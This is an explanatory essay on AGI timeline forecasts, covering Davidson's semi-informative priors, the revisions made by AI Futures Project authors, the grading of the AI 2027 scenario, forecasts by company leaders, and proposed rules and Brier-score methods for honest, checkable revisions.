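In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked how far the failure to build AGI since 1956 should lower expectations. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only what resources were going into AI research and whether AGI had arrived.

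Davidson began with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, its chance of succeeding on the next try is 1 / (n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year would be 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be 20%. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Counting each two years as one try would change the 91% to 83%, even though the research would be the same.

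Davidson let the user choose the starting chance instead. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is 1 / (N + n/v). Here v, which he calls "virtual successes", represents how firmly the forecaster holds the original estimate. The earlier example with an unknown hazard rate is the same formula with N = 21 and v = 1. The next table applies the formula to a starting chance of 1 in 100.

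| Virtual successes (v) | Yearly chance after 50 empty years | After 100 empty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 110 |

Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1, mainly because the resulting changes in probability seemed reasonable to him. Fifty years without success would not greatly surprise someone who had expected a 1% chance each year, so lowering that annual chance to 1 in 600 seemed excessive.

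The starting chance matters more. Davidson's best guess was 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He based it on comparisons he called fairly weak. One was with 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Another was with well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 a year.

If the starting yearly chance of AGI is 1 in 300, the 64 years without AGI lower it only to 1 in 364, and a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,064. Anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away must therefore have got that view almost entirely from their starting assumption rather than from the decades of failure. Those decades are mainly evidence against very high starting chances. Davidson gave equal weight to starting chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and after 64 years without AGI the weight on 1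 in 10 had fallen from a third to about 7%.

He also tried counting growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of calendar years. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

That year has now passed without AGI as Davidson defined it, but 4.6% would be a poor forecast today. His calculation deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, which he listed among its weaknesses, and their abilities are now much better evidence than the number of years without AGI. The Metaculus community, which can consider those abilities, centred its 2026 forecast for general AI on 2030. Davidson's method is more useful for the narrower question of how much the failures since 1956 should count. He concluded that they should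 count for little, which seems right.

### Objections to choosing a prior this way

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the report, objected that AGI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had already conceded that it is unrealistic to treat each year as a separate attempt with the same chance of success, but he argued that the formula could still describe reasonable uncertainty about the total time required. To check, he built a second model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years the two models agreed within a factor of two.

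That agreement holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. A forecaster who knows that three hard steps are left should expect a longer wait than the formula gives, or a shorter one if a single easy step is left. The formula also spreads probability smoothly over time, so it cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before.

A more serious problem is that Davidson chose his numbers in 2021, when he already knew that AGI had not arrived. He tried to choose what would have been reasonable in 1956, but he sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting forecasts looked wrong to him. He was open about this, and it is a sensible way to make someone's beliefs consistent. But it means the 8% partly reflects what he already thought about AGI, so it is not independent support for that view.

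Davidson suggested a better check for future research. Someone could list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, apply the method to each, and see whether the probabilities matched what happened.

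## How have the authors of AGI forecasts since 2020 revised their dates?

Unlike Davidson, most people who have forecast AGI since 2020 have paid close attention to what AI systems can do, and some of their dates have moved by decades. The revisions made by members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, are the easiest to check because the group publishes its members' old dates with links to the original statements. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

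### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the scenario's lead author.

| Time of forecast | Median date for AGI | Reason on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | None |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | He joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | A colleague's argument about the gap between tests and real work |
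| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in AI programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods of extrapolation |
| November 2026 | Group gives 35–65% before 2028 | Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research |

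The first two dates are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match people by 2040, and the AI Futures Project later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. The largest move, from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, has no recorded reason, and part of it may come from forecasting a different event. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", when people lose control of the outcome, would come by 2030, and that could happen some time before or after AGI arrives.

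The record is more complete for 2025. Kokotajlo said that an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028. They estimated when AI would master a set of tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. He added that the argument probably persuaded him because other events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), had already shaped his intuitions.

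Between January 2025 and January 2026 his median moved more than three years later. The passing of one year can't explain that. If he had given AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2025, its failure to arrive would have made his old 57.5% date the new median, which was probably less than a year later. The rest came from news and from rethinking. A critic in January 2026 could have noticed that his date had slipped a little more than a year per year since late 2022, slightly worse than ITER's first operation, and predicted more of the same. Three months later he moved it the other way. (Shane Legg, by contrast, has hardly moved his date since 2011.)

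Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 and then 2035 in 2024, and 2031 when the AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025. By that November it was back to 2035. In 2021 he was deliberately discounting short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are a biased sample. He writes that he forgets exactly why he moved to 2038, but thinks faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, probably played a part. He also writes "I forget why I updated" about the next move, to 2035, but suspects it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

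Few forecasters would admit that. It is weak evidence, since people who spend time together may be repeating one another. The admission also shows how quickly the reasons for a forecast can be forgotten, because Lifland was trying to explain revisions totalling fifteen years that he had made only about two years earlier.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's date also moved earlier. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the human brain and when somebody would have that much. Moravec had counted only the operations needed to run a brain. Cotra also treated better algorithms as extra computation, so a method that needs half as many operations counts as doubling the supply. Her median estimate was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

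In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, although the original date was still 28 years away. She cited some surprisingly fast progress, but she also said she was now picturing a somewhat lower bar for what would count as transformative AI, so some of the ten-year change came from an easier milestone. Lifland lists her revision among the possible reasons for his own move to 2038, so the two changes are not independent evidence that AGI was getting closer.

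### How far did the title invite the confusion?

According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers that wrongly compared the modal year of *AI 2027* with newer medians also misattributed a forecast to Kokotajlo. They reported the default date on the group's forecasting website as his view, though it came from Lifland's estimates. The group had labeled the estimates as Lifland's, but has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

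In October 2026, after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median was actually 2028 when the scenario appeared and the end of 2030 in January. He had moved it by less than three years, and by October he had already reversed part of that change.

Kokotajlo and colleagues share the blame for the confusion of mode and median. The title "AI 2027" gives a single year, and they introduced the scenario as "our best guess". Readers had to open the launch post on Astral Codex Ten to find the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Reporters are still at fault for attributing one man's date to another, but the group has since invited the same misreading again. The title of its November 2026 update says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After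 All". Anyone skimming that title would assume that 2027 had been the prediction.

Writing a scenario step by step can also make its timeline too short. The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, and a writer who chooses the most likely next step each time will usually reach AGI too early. Suppose that AGI requires three stages, each with a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. Choosing the most likely length for each stage gives a three-year story. But the chance that all three stages take one year is 12.5%, and the most likely total is five years. This may not have affected *AI 2027* much. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

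### Grading the scenario by its pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction in the AI 2027 scenario a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. They put the overall pace at about 0.65. The scenario has AI begin to take over its own development around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, reaching that stage would take about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), which moves it to late 2027.

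The worst early miss was on the software test SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

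Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave an overall figure of 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally would have given a more flattering 75% or 84%. For one category, they had published a graph of the length of programming tasks AI could complete, and its curve contained an error. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace of the published curve and 1.04 of the pace of a corrected one. They reported both grades, but the lower one seems fairer because readers had seen the published curve.

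A critic writing in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. On the authors' own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on that speed-up. The scenario's team replied that revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. They also said they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025, so the actual speed-up started from a lower level than the scenario assumed.

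The summer review in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from the authors removing some older predictions, including those for tests in mid-2025. Leaving these out makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a score of the forecasters' accuracy would need to include them. The authors also judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In it, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects, which had not happened as far as the authors knew, and the leading American company had better security than they thought real companies had.

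### How the group turns evidence into dates

The revisions of 2026 began with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon at which he expected a company to prefer AI to all its human programmers, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, both at an 80% success rate, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

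Lowering the bar from three years to one removed about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that moved his forecast for automated programming about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total shift from late 2029 to mid-2028. He may have been right to lower the bar, but nobody could check that decision without sharing his impression of the model.

By August the group had conceded that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would be enough. It now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that they were working at 2 times their unaided speed, that this multiple minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them when the multiple reached 20. The multiple minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

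This result depends heavily on its first number, the speed-up. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times, which would bring automated programming forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit of 1.04 times would delay it to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, had "independently" given nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors admit in a footnote that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. He should therefore have given the agreement little weight. New evidence made the result outdated within three months.

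### Forecasting only the case without a slowdown

In the same August update, the group limited its forecasts to the case without a slowdown. This changed the question they were answering, because the forecasts no longer included the chance that governments or companies delay AGI.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The forecaster's median is therefore before the end of 2028 for the group's question, which assumes no slowdown, but after it for the ordinary question. A newspaper that reported the no-slowdown median as the overall one would make AGI look closer than the forecaster believes.

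The change also weakens comparisons with earlier forecasts. Some of the authors had already been assuming no slowdown before the announcement, so nobody can now tell how much of an old median reflected expected delays.

The new question is useful because it separates a technical judgement from a political one, and a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does not. But it makes the forecasts harder to score. The group campaigns for a slowdown, and if it succeeds, its dates will go untested, like the fusion planners' date of 1998. The question also excludes only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown, and the forecast gives no clear threshold for that. A slowdown by companies could soon test this wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid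 slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

### November 2026

That report was about a study that prompted the group's sharpest revision of the year. For the study, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, or as little as 1.1 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

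If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that scenario too fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

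All six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland revised his forecast more, since in the summer he still thought 2030 looked about right for a superhuman programmer, which is an easier milestone.

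Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had failed and listed possible explanations, but said they could not reach strong conclusions about them. They then kept the model and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a legitimate way to update, but it relies on the small share of simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, which they had the least reason to examine beforehand. Extrapolating recent progress gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

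Anthropic removed confidential material from the public version of METR's report, including what METR said was most of the evidence it considered most useful for judging its central claims. According to 凤凰网, published curves support the 1.9, but there is much less public support for the 80%, and therefore for the 1.7 that the group used.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group revised its dates in the right direction, but somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also argues that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. Kokotajlo's dates tend to move in the same direction several times in a row. Nordhaus found this pattern in economists who absorbed news too slowly, but the medians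 alone aren't enough to tell whether Kokotajlo did the same.

### Whose code did Amodei mean?

Company leaders have made bolder forecasts over shorter periods, usually without publishing a history of them. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first forecast expired in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

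Amodei did not say whose code he meant, which left room for him to reinterpret the forecast later. In October 2025 he said that it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with. But he had been discussing what AI would do to jobs, so the natural reading is that he meant programmers' code in general, and on that reading the forecast failed.

Even the narrow version was doubtful. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in late 2025 that AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to its products, and a larger share of the code they used once and threw away. A majority is well short of 90%. Redwood Research also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported that AI was making them only 20–40% faster, so AI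 could write most of the lines without doing most of the work.

Still, Amodei was closer than people who expected little to change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they say six months, listeners should expect six to eighteen. He says he underestimated progress himself, which makes him more credible. However, his rule comes from a short period of very fast progress, and nobody has shown that it works for forecasts of AGI.

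### Musk's AGI dates

In July 2020 Elon Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Both forecasts had expired by the end of 2025, and AI still could not do many things that ordinary people can. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be no later than 2027.

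He moved his date back by one to two years between the second and third statements, which were less than two years apart. As with his self-driving cars, each new date was still only a short time away. He never specified how to compare an AI with "any single human", so judges might disagree about a program that proves theorems but can't run a small business.

### Fixing in advance what would prove Anthropic wrong

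In March 2025, Anthropic made an unusual official forecast when it advised the White House on AI policy: it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, with enough computing power to run millions of copies. Redwood Research found that the company's confidence varied between texts. In its blog post, Anthropic wrote "we expect" and attributed this to an essay in which Amodei had said only that such AI "could come as early as 2026" or take much longer. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it would be built during the presidential term ending in January 2029.

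Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance and proposed a test before the deadline. It would count the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help;
- do virtually all the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

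The start of July is a generous deadline, because most people would take "early 2027" to end sooner. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

Redwood Research also worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before the system it forecast for March 2027. In *AI 2027*, a comparable system appears in September 2027. Redwood judged that reality in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, so about 27 months of the scenario's progress had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027. It therefore shortened the scenario's remaining timeline to about 60% of its original length.

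| Date | What Redwood Research thought Anthropic's forecast implied |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
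| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Redwood Research itself expected progress by December 2026 to roughly match the checkpoint for March 2026. Anthropic had not agreed to these checkpoints, so missing one would not strictly refute its forecast, but without them there would have been little to check before the deadline.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times in April 2026, ahead of the June checkpoint, but Kokotajlo's guess in August was only 2. METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with either. Lifland and colleagues derived a 70% speed-up in AI progress from METR's figures, and Redwood Research had argued that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up progress by only about that much. If both estimates are right, engineers at Anthropic are already well past the September checkpoint. Alternatively, AI may be helping with much more than engineering, or METR may have guessed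 too high.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* conceded an error in an earlier forecast, which had assumed that AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results was about 4 times as long as on METR's tests. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was still two or three times shorter. The author now expected faster progress in 2026 than they had before.

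Anthropic's forecast expires in the middle of 2027. If powerful AI arrives by then, the evidence will favour Anthropic's estimate of 50% over Redwood Research's original 6% by about 8 to 1, and if it does not, the evidence will favour Redwood Research's estimate by a little less than 2 to 1.

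## What rules would make revisions of AI timelines honest?

Redwood Research had to write a test for Anthropic's forecast because Anthropic had not published one. Forecasters could avoid this problem, and most of the others described so far, by following a few rules when they publish a forecast, while it is pending, at its deadline and afterwards. The rules would let readers see how accurate a forecaster had been and why a date had moved, though they would not make anyone more accurate.

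### When publishing a forecast

The forecaster should define the milestone and name someone else to judge it. When Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of the code, he did not say whose code, so he could later count his own company's. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The term "AGI" is not enough by itself, and *Best practices*, Parallel Forecast's guide to writing technical forecasting questions, gives it as an example of an ambiguous term.

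The judge also needs a second source in case the first one fails. Rethink Priorities describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the official answer was no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

Forecasters should give probabilities for at least three dates and label the modal year and the median separately. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had printed their medians beside the title of *AI 2027* in April 2025, newspapers would have found it much harder to confuse the two.

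Forecasters should also state any conditions and say how a judge will know whether they were met. The American fusion planners attached a budget to each of their dates in 1976, so readers can still check whether Congress provided the money. Simon mentioned the extra effort he had expected on computer chess only after his deadline had passed. Giving a second probability for the case in which the condition fails also helps, because a judge can then score the forecast either way.

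### Before the deadline

Each time a forecast changes, the forecaster should log the date, the old and new figures, and how much of the change came from new evidence, a new model or a new definition. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her date ten years earlier but said she was also picturing an easier milestone, and readers can't tell how many of the ten years came from that. Forecasters can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and recalculating after each step. The AI Futures Project now publishes numbered reasons for its revisions, though in its April 2026 list it did not say how many months each reason moved the forecast. Forecasters need to write their reasons down at once because they can forget them; Eli Lifland had forgotten some of his within about two years.

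Changes to the wording belong in the log too. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tracked a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its title originally said "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began. In July 2024, when nobody knew which side the clarification would help, someone changed this to "by the end of 2025" and recorded the change and its date in the description. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two readings would have given opposite answers.

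Metaculus' administrators also sometimes clarify open questions, but they consider whether this would be unfair to people who forecast based on the old meaning. They think clarifications are usually most appropriate soon after a question opens, when forecasters can still adjust with little harm to their scores.

### At the deadline

The judge should grade the original wording before hearing the forecaster's explanation. Ray Kurzweil argued for generous readings while grading his own predictions. Simon graded looser versions of his predictions than the ones he had published, which would have been harder with the 1958 text printed above his answer.

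If the forecaster gave a probability, the judge can calculate a Brier score, where lower is better. The judge subtracts 1 from the probability if the milestone arrived, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result.

| Probability given | Score if the milestone arrives | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

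A simpler rule would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers giving forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on whatever happened. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would then expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for reporting 70%, but 0.70 points for reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p but reports q should expect p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only if q equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

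A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance should expect to score 0.21 on average, and will score 0.09 if the event doesn't happen. That is better than expected, but a forecaster whose 30% was far too high would get the same score. Judges learn more by averaging over many unrelated forecasts, or by comparing people who answered the same question.

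Forecasters can explain a missed prediction once they have published its grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says that "the funding call was wrong, and we graded it a miss", then argues that the robots still lacked proven customers. That may be true, and readers can weigh it without wondering whether it changed the grade.

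### After the deadline

Forecasters who revise a timeline should keep the old text public and put any correction, with its date, beside it. Metaculus has a similar rule for withdrawn forecasts. Forecasters stop earning points when they withdraw, but they keep their scores for the days when the forecast stood, and the forecast remains in the record of the community's prediction. If Yudkowsky had withdrawn his early views this way, readers could see which ones he had dropped and when.

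Forecasters should also say how much less they trust the model or argument that failed. In 2008, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology moved its dates back five years but kept the phrase "almost certainly" for the last of them. If it had been required to state its trust in its method as a number, it would have had to explain why the five-year delay had not lowered that number.

Forecasters should show readers how much a missed prediction lowers their confidence in a model, whether the model was too slow or too fast. When their model proved too slow in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared its results with those of five simpler methods. The model had given less than a 4% chance to what METR then reported. Suppose they had been 80% confident in it and 20% confident in a rival model that gave the same result a 20% chance. Their confidence in their own model should then have fallen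 to (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 44% or lower.

A forecast of "not before 2032" needs scoring on the day the event happens, without waiting for 2032.

### A notice for a missed date

Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2038. The forecaster got these figures by averaging two models with equal weight. The fast model gave a 45% chance by the end of 2026, and the slow one gave 15%. AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026.

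The forecaster first removes the 30% chance assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest. The chance by the end of 2030 becomes (50 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 29%, and the chance by the end of 2038 becomes (75 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 64%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 65% chance, because 65 is halfway between 30 and 100. The original forecast rose by 25 points in the eight years after 2030. If it rose in a straight line, it reached 65% after 4.8 years, in late 2035.

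The forecaster should then publish something like this:

> In January 2024 I gave AGI, as defined on this page, a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2038. I have not revised these figures since. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2026, as the judge I named in 2024 has confirmed, and my Brier score for that date is 0.09. Ruling out the years that have passed gives a 29% chance by the end of 2030, or about 7% for each year from 2027, and 64% by the end of 2038. My median moves from the end of 2030 to late 2035. The weight I give to my fast model falls from 50% to 39%, and the new figures include this change. My definition and conditions have not changed. The original forecast is below. I will publish any change based on new evidence separately.

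The 39% comes from Bayes' rule. The fast model gave a 55% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 and the slow one gave 85%, so the fast model's new share is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85). Removing the past years from the combined forecast has the same effect as reweighting the two models, so subtracting more for lost trust would count the same miss twice. If the forecaster now thinks both models were bad, the log should record that as a change of model.

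Now suppose that in early 2027 an AI system completes a month-long research project without help. The forecaster judges this twice as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 as if it won't. The odds of arrival by then were 29 to 71, or 0.4. Doubling them gives 0.8, or a probability of 44%. The other 56% is spread over later dates in the same proportions as before, so half of it falls between 2031 and 2038.

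| | January 2024 | After 2026 ends without AGI | After the new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2026 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 29% | 44% |
| By the end of 2038 | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Median date | End of 2030 | Late 2035 | Summer 2032 |

The empty years pushed the forecast back by almost five years, and one judgement about one project brought it forward by more than three. The first and last columns show only the net slip of less than two years. If the project turns out to have had human help after all, it will be clear which figures to restore.

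The evidence in the second step must be new. The forecaster can't reuse AGI's failure to arrive, or a 2025 result that an earlier revision already covered. If there were earlier revisions, the calculation should start from the latest one, and the judge should score both it and the original forecast.

### How the State of AI Report grades itself

Each State of AI Report ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's report grades each one as a hit, partial or miss, with a short reason. By its own count, the State of AI Report has made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. It counts a partial as half a hit. The table also shows the results if partials count as zero or as full hits.

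| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Partials as half | Partials in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

This practice catches forecasters who quietly drop or rewrite old predictions, because the authors never edit the wording after publication. They are also strict about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked the prediction as a miss in 2019 and have not changed the grade, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They write that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", which is a good answer to the off-on-timing defence.

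Partial credit is the weak point in the scoring. The authors grade their own work and tell readers to treat partials with suspicion. The success rate for the predictions from 2025 is 20% if the five partials count as misses and 70% if they count in full. The site has also counted partials inconsistently. Its scorecard advertised 66% "with partial credit" for the first 59 predictions, which counts partials in full, while its audit gave 59% for the same predictions.

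One of the five predictions graded partial was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report graded it before the November elections, when nobody could know whether the second half was right. The report then included it in *The Calls We Got Right*, with a note explaining the partial grade. It would have been better to leave the prediction open for another month.

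Splitting a prediction in advance would remove most of the need for partial credit. One prediction could have covered opposition and another election results, with each graded right or wrong. For cases that nobody foresaw, Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests letting the judge declare that the event happened, say, 75%. Someone who had forecast 30% would get a Brier score of (0.30 − 0.75)², or about 0.20. This is fairer than forcing a yes or a no, but it still relies on the judge's discretion, so the forecaster should not be the judge.

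The report's predictions also come without probabilities. It says that many were about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. A 48% hit rate would mean the forecasters were far too cautious if they had thought each prediction 20% likely, but badly overconfident if they had thought each 80% likely. Outsiders can't tell which by judging the predictions' difficulty themselves. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", but only two of the ten fully came true.

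### What Metaculus, Long Bets and private bets add

Metaculus fixes the criteria, the judge and the probabilities in advance, which prevents most reinterpretation. It marks a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question did not allow for them. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score. For its most important questions, Metaculus can name a "resolution council", a person or group with authority to decide the outcome, and other forecasters could easily do the same.

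A forecasting platform may not record why forecasters changed their minds, because they can move the slider without giving a reason. Questions that depend on an outside body can also end without a clear answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when a well-known contest would recognise an AI that had passed a Turing test. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous, so the five people who had forecast the date learned nothing about their accuracy.

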